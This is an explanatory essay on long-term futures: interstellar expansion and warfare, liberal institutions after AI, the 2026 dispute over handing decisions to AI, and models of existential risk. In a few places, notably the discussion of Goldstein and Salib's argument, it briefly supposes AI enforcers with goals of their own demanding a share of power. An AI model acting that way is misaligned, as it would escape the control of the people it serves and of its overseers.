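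But extra speed may take so little energy that every group could have it. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, raising the speed of antimatter probes from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would increase the sunlight needed to launch them from 2.3 hours' worth to two or three days' worth, not counting extra losses to dust. Each further gain would take more energy and save less time, since nothing travels faster than light. A group that wanted to enjoy the galaxy could nearly match the locusts' speed by giving up a few days of sunlight. With 500-ton replicators, it would have to give up many thousands of years of sunlight, and the locusts' willingness to burn everything would matter much more.

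A rival who leaves early is harder to match. Carlsmith lists other advantages, including caring less about reflection, having no rules against lying or cruelty, and having no fragile human bodies to protect. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require considerable control over competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like minds or limits on their growth. Carlsmith finds this remedy frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Anyone with the power to stop every dangerous competitor could also stop harmless ones.

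A commenter on the talk thought these measures were less necessary, because they saw about an 80% chance that space warfare mostly favours defence. By that estimate, leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence wins, but doesn't share their confidence.

### Attack and defence between stars

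An attacker would always have old information. 80,000 Hours gives the example of firing a laser at our galaxy from Andromeda. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes just as long to travel back. Stars move predictably enough to hit after five million years, but a habitat that occasionally changes course could be almost anywhere. Even at 100 light years, where the delay is 200 years, a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could be more than six million kilometres from its expected position, about 16 times the distance to the Moon.

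On the other hand, a laser gives no warning, because no signal can outrun it, and very fast missiles give little. Sensors one light year out would provide about 40 days' notice of a missile travelling at 90% of light speed, but less than four days at 99%. Large structures that can't dodge might therefore be very vulnerable, and the most efficient way to collect a star's energy may depend on such structures.

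Destroying a system is also much easier than capturing it. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, an invasion ship has to carry fuel to slow down, and that fuel adds weight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion probe travelling at 80% of light speed starts out about 450,000 times as heavy as the part that lands. Settlers face the same problem, but they need to land only one small replicator on an undefended rock, while an invader would have to land enough to defeat the industry of an entire star system.

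Stone estimates that a developed star system could hold off an equal attacker with a fifth of the attacker's effort, perhaps even a twentieth. Defenders can repair damage with nearby materials and may keep ships outside the system to reoccupy it after an attack. The attacker wouldn't know for a century whether a strike at 100 light years had worked. But Stone expects a close fight in the first years after settlement, because the defenders have built very little.

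A five-to-one defensive advantage wouldn't by itself make borders permanent. It would protect a system from one neighbour of the same size, but six neighbours could combine against it, and our galaxy has about 250 billion stars. Lasting shares would require a much larger advantage, or alliances that could defend their members against other alliances. Every system might also have to maintain surveillance and protective dust clouds forever.

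The physics is unsettled. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that Millidge's conclusion in favour of defence may survive even though several steps in the argument fail. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would bend light around it and focus some of that light on the habitats.

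### Would expansion bring permanent insecurity?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that settling space would make people less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney points out that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and he expects settlements on other worlds to become independent and possibly hostile. Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different beliefs, and that no government could rule them all because its orders and police would arrive far too late. Without a common authority, each group would have to fear the others, and even peaceful groups might attack first because they couldn't be sure their neighbours were peaceful.

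The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described this problem in the seventeenth century, but fear alone doesn't make it sensible to strike first, because the strike also has to work. If the defender can survive and rebuild, the attacker has made an enemy of someone who might never have been hostile. Deudney's argument is therefore strongest inside the solar system, where weapons could arrive within days or months and a few planets hold most of the population. Between distant stars, Torres's argument depends on whether a first strike could destroy everything that might strike back.

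*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) discusses dangers that could spread across a galaxy, some of which might be used as weapons. They include self-replicating machines that attack any civilisation they find. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and a sufficiently violent event could tip one spot into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance this is physically possible.

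Stone worries mainly about the number of independent groups. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever releasing such a weapon, and people settled a billion systems, the chance of at least one release would be 63%. If each system's chance were one in a million, a release would be practically certain. Defence dominance would not help, and a treaty would have to bind everyone.

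The calculation assumes that the groups choose independently, which they wouldn't if every probe carried AI enforcers with the same ban on such weapons. Interstellar travel is hard enough that people may have very capable AI, and plenty of time to prepare those enforcers, before anyone leaves. Stone also thinks effective government might have to exist before settlement starts. If such weapons are possible, a galaxy of fully independent settlements probably couldn't last, but one where settlements shared that ban and were otherwise largely free might.

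The expansion of the universe will eventually separate galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity so quickly that no ship or signal could cross between them. Groups in different clusters would then be safe from one another, whatever weapons they had, though groups in the same cluster would not.

### Meeting someone else

An order that starts on Earth may eventually meet one from elsewhere. A model that Hanson published in 2021 with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, a planet's chance of having completed them all rises steeply with time. With six steps, a planet twice as old is about 64 times as likely to have done so. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so we would expect most civilisations to appear long after ours.

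Their explanation is that some civilisations expand quickly and fill the space around them, so that no new ones can arise there. Civilisations like ours have to appear before that happens. We don't see the expanding ones because they travel nearly as fast as the light they emit. If one started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light, it would be visible from here for about a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

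The four researchers fitted the model to the available evidence and found that expanding civilisations probably control 40% to 50% of the universe already, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. An order built on Earth could therefore have about a billion years without outside interference, far less than the trillions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* considers.

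That limit applies to the order's isolation, and the order itself might survive contact. If defence is easy, the two sides might just keep what they held, with a new border between them. If attack is easy, a billion-year-old regime could face an opponent as advanced as itself for the first time.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. None seem to have come. This fits the idea that expanding civilisations are rare and far apart, but it would also fit a universe in which there are none, in which case the billion-year limit would not apply.

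### Launch capacity in 2026

The closest present-day equivalent of a first-come claim is the American lead in rockets. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, announced in *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its giant reusable rocket, is flying. That figure is a projection, and much depends on price. Another Forethought discussion concluded that data centres in orbit would make sense only if Starship brought launch costs down towards $100 per kilogram or less.

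Parrack and Davidson considered whether the United States could use such a lead to "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, includes interceptors in orbit. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. An American shield that threatened to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless would give them a strong motive to do so early. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. The military wants to stay ahead. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, General Stephen Whiting (2026) told a Senate committee that the country must "accelerate our advantage in space".

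The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but American law lets companies own what they mine there. Firms such as AstroForge have already raised money to mine asteroids. Stone notes that no law prevents anyone from building a Dyson swarm.

A lead in rockets alone probably wouldn't last, since other countries can build rockets too. The lead could last much longer if the leader used it to set up factories in space that built more factories from material on asteroids or the Moon. Most of the leader's equipment would then be made in space instead of launched from Earth, so a rival with equally good rockets would still be far behind. Parrack and Davidson think the prospect of such a lead could affect a wider bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens. China would have more to offer while it could still threaten American launch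 sites and satellites than after American industry in space could grow by itself.

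## Markets and democracy carried into the far future

Unlike most of the lasting orders described so far, markets and elections already exist. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that these institutions are the best way to govern the far future, even with powerful AI, explosive growth and settlements around other stars. Goldstein and Salib expect them to need updating, perhaps radically.

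Their proposal would fix a few rules, such as property rights, regular elections and limits on government, while letting technology, leaders and opinions change. They imagine a vast hierarchy of federations in which the broadest levels impose the fewest requirements, so planets can govern themselves in very different ways.

Goldstein and Salib think that warnings about lock-in underrate how well markets and democracies correct themselves. Karl Marx saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, including falling wages and the concentration of wealth, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democratic governments built welfare states. Nobody in Marx's time could have predicted that the kind of person who then mined coal would a century later work as an ultrasound technician, and this change didn't require anyone to plan it.

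One success doesn't show that the same institutions would work after an intelligence explosion. Goldstein and Salib therefore ask whether the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold.

| Argument | How they think it fares in the far future |
|---|---|
| Prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people | AI may combine the knowledge better, but people would still reveal it through their choices |
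| Markets move goods to those who value them most | Holds if governments can correct market failures, some of which should shrink |
| Competition rewards invention | Holds for as long as there is something left to invent |
| Elections pool what voters know | Weaker |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | No obvious change |
| Votes make promises to the poor credible | Uncertain, possibly stronger |
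| Elections remove bad leaders and policies | Stronger |
| Democracy lets people with different values compromise | Possibly stronger |

### Markets without scarcity of intelligence

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is held by people who can't put it into words. Somebody choosing between a larger flat and a shorter commute may not know which they prefer until they see the prices. An AI planner could process far more data than a Soviet ministry, but it would still need people to make such choices. Hayek's argument is less convincing if AI can read preferences directly, a possibility discussed in an interview with Forethought.

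Their second argument rests on two theorems. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Even a superintelligent planner couldn't improve on such an outcome. But the theorems don't show that an ideal market would beat an ideal planner, so the choice between them depends on what happens when things go wrong. Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that nobody should choose institutions on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord.

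Real markets fail when a few owners dominate, when trades harm bystanders, when deals cost too much to make, or when buyers ignore the distant future. AI could make it cheaper to detect fraud, measure pollution and enforce contracts. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the long run, though they would mostly prefer investments whose benefits they could keep.

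Domination by a few owners is the hardest of these problems in space, where the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet Standard Oil and U.S. Steel don't dominate world markets today. Owners can sell a resource to people with better uses for it, and if they hoard it, others have a reason to invent substitutes. In the interview, they doubted that anyone could monopolise energy from space, because newcomers could always add more.

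The comparison with today's markets is weaker than it looks. The American government broke up Standard Oil, but to break up the holdings of someone who owns a thousand star systems, somebody would need comparable power over that owner. There may also be no substitute for matter and energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if two owners both want as many stars as possible and don't mind waiting, neither will sell. Goldstein and Salib answer that such owners can still gain by specialising and sharing inventions. That's true, but it wouldn't change their shares. If one power owns 90 stars and another owns 10, and they invent a way to get twice as much from each star, both are twice as well off and the first still has nine times as much.

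### Why leaders need voters

When voters are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large electorate can be much more reliable than any of its members. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two policies, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. Goldstein and Salib concede that this advantage matters less once technology makes individuals very accurate. A single person with an AI adviser that was right 99.9% of the time would do as well as the 1,001 voters. If everybody consulted the same adviser, they would all make the same mistakes.

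Selectorate theory, a model from political science, explains why democratic leaders spend more on things that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader of 100 people has 100 units to spend, and spending them on roads and schools would be worth 3 units to each person. If the leader needs only 10 supporters to stay in power, private gifts of 10 units each are the better way to win their support. If the leader needs 51, the gifts come to less than 2 units each, so roads and schools work better.

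The paper finds no obvious reason for this to change, but its model depends on how many supporters a leader needs, and a leader who needed none could keep all 100 units. According to Forethought, the paper acknowledges that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for human supporters.

Elections also solve a problem of trust between rich and poor, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled. Suppose the poor could overthrow the rich in only one year out of ten. The rich offer them 30 units a year, but the poor know that the rich would stop paying in the nine safe years, so the offer is worth only 3 a year on average. If a revolution would leave the poor 10 a year better off, they have reason to revolt. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because they can keep voting for the payments and the rich would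 need a coup to end the payments.

If AI surveillance made revolution impossible, the rich would have no reason to make the offer. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology might also give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI enforcers might have goals of their own and demand a share. Neither reply is very comforting. A government threatened by citizens with biological weapons might choose total surveillance over welfare, and AI enforcers might win a share only for themselves.

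Their argument about correcting errors is stronger. Voters can remove a government when they see that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. This is more valuable when nobody can predict the effects of new technology and when a bad ruler might live for thousands of years. But voters still have to recognise failure. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

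Finally, democracy lets people with different values live together and argue. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral arguments that might change their minds. Goldstein and Salib answer that a movement that isolates itself may die out, while one that seeks converts has to hear the other side. In space, however, a well-defended settlement 1,000 light years from its neighbours could isolate itself and keep its opinions without losing anything to them.

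### Would anyone agree to lock-in?

Goldstein and Salib mainly object to the starting point of *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent one. They don't see why the members of a plural society would agree to create one when contracts and legislation already let them make binding promises.

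This is a good reason to doubt that the world's powers would draw up a permanent constitution in ordinary times. It's weaker in an emergency, when frightened people may want security above all, or between two armed rivals, because no ordinary contract can bind an army. It also doesn't apply to a coup or a decisive lead, since neither requires general agreement.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that fixed values would do much harm while markets and elections still worked, because trade can benefit even entirely selfish people. Carlsmith, however, thinks that good futures need at least some powerful people who care about what is good. Goldstein and Salib measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and they admit that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare is something else, such as pleasure or friendship.

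### What has to be fixed for the rest to stay open

Democracy today relies on voters being hard to make. Raising a child takes many years, and the child may grow up to vote against its parents. An AI voter would be cheap and could share its maker's politics exactly. Suppose one costs $2,000 a year to run, as in the earlier example of wages for digital workers, but needs to run only on polling day. Somebody could then run 160 million of them, roughly the number of people who vote in an American presidential election, for less than $900 million.

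Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny votes to AI systems that only do what a particular person wants, since that person already has a vote. It could cap the total share of AI votes, limit copying, or require new AI voters to vary randomly in ideology or to hold basic liberal values. An ordinary majority shouldn't be able to repeal these rules, because the first majority made up of copies would do so.

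Some rule also has to stop voters or leaders from abolishing elections. Suppose one election in a thousand brings in a government willing and able to abolish them. With an election every four years, democracy has a 78% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only an 8% chance of lasting 10,000. Countries such as Spain and Portugal recovered democracy after long dictatorships. If AI enforcers made a dictatorship permanent, democracy could not recover from even one such government.

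If abolition needed approval at two successive elections, and the two results were independent, the risk over 10,000 years would fall to about 0.25%. But the same public mood might last through both elections, and a government that commanded the army might not wait for the second. So the rules also need enforcers who will follow them even against an officeholder's orders, which brings back the AI-enforced constitution in a more limited form.

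The minimum therefore seems to be fixed rules about who can vote, when elections take place and whom armed AI systems obey. People could still change their religion, taxes, industries and rulers. But even these rules could be unjust. A 10% cap on AI votes might protect people from being outvoted by AI systems that copy themselves, or it might permanently oppress billions of minds that deserved equal treatment. Goldstein and Salib say that the right choice depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. Nobody knows whether they do, and the rules may have to become hard to change before anyone finds out.

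### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he suggests protecting free speech and political experiments, and perhaps stopping any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He fears that without such limits, the cultures with the most military power would eventually eliminate the rest, whatever their moral merits.

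The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good future would be. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as fixing humanity's values or settling the stars.

Goldstein and Salib suspect that the long reflection would be illiberal in practice. Even at 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. They argue that people couldn't spend two centuries preparing for changes on that scale unless they first blocked growth. If the long reflection only means that people keep debating their values as they change the world, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

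As a middle option, a society could let its economy grow and postpone only what it couldn't undo, such as permanent claims to other stars. It would lose very little by waiting if nobody else was leaving, but somebody would have to control every launcher until the delay ended.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a more general goal. A viatopia is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one possible version. People can work toward a viatopia without knowing where society should end up, because abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war are useful to societies with very different aims. MacAskill's provisional list also includes keeping many futures possible, helping better arguments win, and making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily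 overturn them.

MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has usually gone badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Solving problems one at a time may not be enough when many huge problems arrive together and people have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. Goldstein and Salib are more comfortable with gradual adjustment, and they object to MacAskill's formal threshold, which counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

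They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. The expected value is 10%, if we ignore whatever a failed attempt would be worth. Keeping democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. Only the coup could reach a viatopia, but it would be a terrible choice. The example shows why nobody should simply maximise the chance of crossing a threshold. MacAskill needn't recommend that, because one can use the threshold to describe a good waystation and still choose the plan with the higher expected value.

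Robin Hanson's objection applies to all of these plans. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world, or competition could gradually make the fittest values universal. MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long reflection. Hanson thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. Hanson suspects many people want regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

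The objection also applies to Goldstein and Salib's rules for AI voters. If one country limits copying and another doesn't, the second may soon have far more AI workers and soldiers, so an effective limit might have to cover the whole world.

The danger depends on what the enforcer may regulate. Antitrust agencies have restrained companies for over a century without gaining power over matters such as religion, but courts, elections and foreign rivals constrain them. A world regulator would have no foreign rivals. It would be safest with a short list of duties, such as counting voters and banning certain weapons, and several independent bodies able to stop it from adding more. Hanson's preference for less regulation is also risky, because unrestrained competition might produce the single dominant power that everyone here wants to avoid.

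### States that no longer need their people

Democracies developed in states that needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, AI could end that need. The comparison with Marx doesn't rebut this argument, because workers in the industrial age could strike and revolt, and AI might remove that kind of pressure.

Supporters of the objection often point to rentier states, such as Gulf monarchies that live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that the economist Hazem Beblawi defined such states more narrowly, as ones whose income comes mainly from abroad and involves only a few people in its production. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could threaten to stop production. If redistribution gave most citizens a stake in AI, the state would depend on them. Citizens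 would also remain the main customers, so companies would keep making what people want.

But capital is easier to seize than labour. A government can't seize a striking surgeon's skill, but it could seize a data centre and order the AI systems inside to keep working. Owners would have much less leverage than workers had, especially if AI police carried out the seizure.

Goldstein and Salib think that voters would have influence even if one private company owned all the AI, because the majority could tax or expropriate it. They cite Norway, which has remained responsive to its citizens despite its oil wealth. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Goldstein and Salib also assume that the company and the government would obey the vote,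 and the objection is that they might not.

They also doubt that human labour would necessarily become worthless. Suppose chips are so scarce that an hour of AI work is worth $1,000, and a person takes an hour to do something an AI could do in six minutes. An employer could save money by paying the person up to $100. If factories then make so many chips that an AI hour costs only $1, the same work is worth ten cents. Wages could therefore rise for a while as AI improved and later collapse. Wages could also become too low to live on if AI bid up the price of the land or energy people need.

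These replies show that democracy could keep an AI economy working for its citizens as long as elections still decide who governs, but not that elections would keep that power. Citizens could best protect it while governments still need them, by spreading ownership of AI and making military systems refuse illegal orders.

### What the workshops found

Researchers have looked for better answers at a series of workshops on "post-AGI civilisational equilibria", meaning arrangements that could last once AI outperforms people. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, an organiser, left the July 2025 meeting worried, having heard no plausible path that protects human interests. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he also fears that the event might wrongly suggest that experts have the situation under control.

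Duvenaud thought historical parallels helped, because the main forces that will shape the future aren't a total mystery. Speakers offered partial proposals. Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might have healthy relationships like those between parents and children, and Aviv Ovadya discussed AI delegates that could help democracies cope. Duvenaud wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

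*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third workshop, following the second in December 2025. It still listed as an open question whether any equilibrium preserves human values that aren't competitive. The programme for May 2026 included talks on a typical, reasonably good future and on bargaining at scale. A good equilibrium may exist, but the people looking for one hadn't agreed on an answer.

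### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people expect a superintelligent AI to find the answer and would let it govern. In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what Ball called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will run governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable rather than good.

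The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard much the same from people in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let such an AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that once machines are clearly safer, refusing to use them causes deaths. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical"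 decisions over to AI, though Amodei had added that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly opposed a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro reported that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei also accused rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original article. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from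 more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful but hard to maintain. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. But if AI systems set interest rates, drafted laws and ran hospitals, elected politicians might remain formally in charge, yet voters couldn't take the work back once no human knew how to do it. Building AI raises the same problem. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of its codebase in September, and Amodei warned that recursive self-improvement might need limits.

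In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Amodei's denial matches earlier public statements, but argues that the companies have no workable alternative. One proposal from the debate would use well-aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep people in control, but it would also need a cap on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that the only plan that would be less bad is not building superintelligence.

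Goldstein and Salib would extend the vote to AI systems with values of their own but give none of them the final say. A superintelligent AI could publish its proposals and defend them like anybody else, and the public could reject them. Goldstein and Salib admit that the AI might struggle to persuade people and so have little effect.

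## What each outcome would mean for human welfare

People can benefit from change or from order only if they survive. If the risk of an existential catastrophe stays at r per century, the average wait for one is 1/r centuries. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six. If it stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last six centuries, counting the one in which the catastrophe happens. At one in 10,000, Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, humanity could expect to last 10,000 centuries.

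| Risk per century | Average wait for a catastrophe | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 centuries | 16% | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 centuries | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 centuries | 99.9% | 99% |

Some kinds of lasting instability are incompatible with long survival. Governments, fashions and religions could keep changing for a million years, but a world that kept inventing new ways to kill everyone would probably not last nearly that long.

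### A temporary time of danger

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. On this hypothesis, if they survive the next few centuries, the risk might fall to a very low level and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that anyone who thinks the present risk is high needs this hypothesis to show that reducing the risk has astronomical value. He also argues that the usual arguments for the hypothesis are weak.

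Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and people halve it for this century only. That adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. If the risk is 2% in every century, halving it for this century adds only one point, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. When the risk is higher, halving it saves more lives now, but the expected future is shorter.

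The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. The next table uses Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. They assume that the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
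| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. For the person whose danger ends after a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. The person who faces it all year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

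It is unclear why the risk would fall so far, so soon, since future weapons should be more destructive than present ones. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither gives much detail about how. Uniting the world's countries would help, since each would stop leaving the problem to the others. But a country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so joining a single world power would make prevention at most 20 times as important to its government. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but these are a tiny part of the total risk. A plague or a hostile AI that could reach everybody on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

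Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI could put civilisation under a single power able to manage the remaining risks. After an intelligence explosion, this would be the most plausible way for the danger to end quickly, and AI that enforced a ban on a short list of weapons might be enough. The hypothesis that the danger will end soon also matters even if it is unlikely. If there is only a 10% chance that the risk per century will drop from one in six to one in 10,000 after this century, humanity would still last more than 800 centuries on average, though nearly all of that average comes from the one case in ten where the drop happens.

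### Whether faster progress makes people safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. They first assume that the risk in any year depends on what technology exists. Suppose people must pass through a range of technologies that carry a risk of 0.1% a year. If this takes 100 years, they have about a 90% chance of getting through. If it takes 50, the chance is about 95%. If they stop halfway and stay there, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Even returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

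They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the planner accepts dangerous technology. As they get richer, another dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists expect in pollution.

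The result depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of their next dollar by 2^γ. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, people want more consumption too strongly for the risk to fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a typical estimate. With 2% growth and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

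Faster research can increase the total risk if discovery is itself dangerous. Suppose doubling the speed of research quadruples the risk per year. People then get through each range of technologies in half the time, but the total risk doubles. An intelligence explosion might well be like this, since thousands of inventions could arrive before anyone had learned to handle the earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous here, and that a complete halt would be safest if all the risk came from discovery. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high.

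The weakest part of the model is the planner, because safety benefits the whole world and each country therefore has reason to let others pay for it. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a powerful AI's values might become fixed before anyone had recognised the danger, in which case the extra spending on safety might never come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology down would reduce the total risk only if there were a severe and lasting failure of policy. An arms race between two AI powers could easily be such a failure.

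### Living with lasting change

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much people would gain from endless growth. It assumes that average consumption today is about nine times the level at which life is barely worth living. With γ at 1.5, people at that average already have about 67% of the welfare that unlimited consumption could provide. Becoming ten times richer would raise this to 89%, and a thousand times richer to 99%. Most of the material gain would therefore come early, and endless upheaval would add little more. But these figures leave out new kinds of benefit, such as a cure for ageing or severe depression, which could be worth far more than any amount of extra consumption. They are also based on an average, and many people today live on much less.

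Insecurity would not shrink in the same way. In an economy that doubled every six months, output would grow 256-fold in four years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that such growth would be so destabilising that most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would want to slow it. Ordinary people would have even more trouble keeping up. If a landlord's AI thought a thousand times faster than the tenants, a month's notice would give it the equivalent of 82 years to prepare the landlord's case. The tenants would need an AI of their own, and their security would depend on whether it really acted in their interests.

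The main advantage of lasting change is that mistakes need not be permanent. Forethought suggests giving every major new law an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson wanted laws to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. The agreements that created Intelsat, the first global satellite network, were also temporary, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later.

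After an intelligence explosion, it would be hard to decide how long a law should last before it comes up for renewal. If the economy doubled every six months, it would grow about 270-billion-fold in 19 years, and a law about AI or space might be badly out of date long before it expired. Forethought mentions measuring the period in computation or subjective time instead. But minds that think a thousand times faster than people would experience 19 years in about a calendar week, which would leave human voters almost no time to discuss the renewal.

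Change can remove good laws as well as correct mistakes. If competition determines what comes next, the result may be wages too low for any human to live on, or minds that feel nothing.

### Living under a permanent order

Suppose good governments last 40 years on average, bad ones last 10, and the two always alternate. People then live under good government 80% of the time. If somebody made the current government permanent at a random moment, there would be an 80% chance that it was good and a 20% chance that it was bad. The expected share of time under good government would be the same, but a bad government would never end. A permanent order is better on average than change only if the people who create it are likely to choose well.

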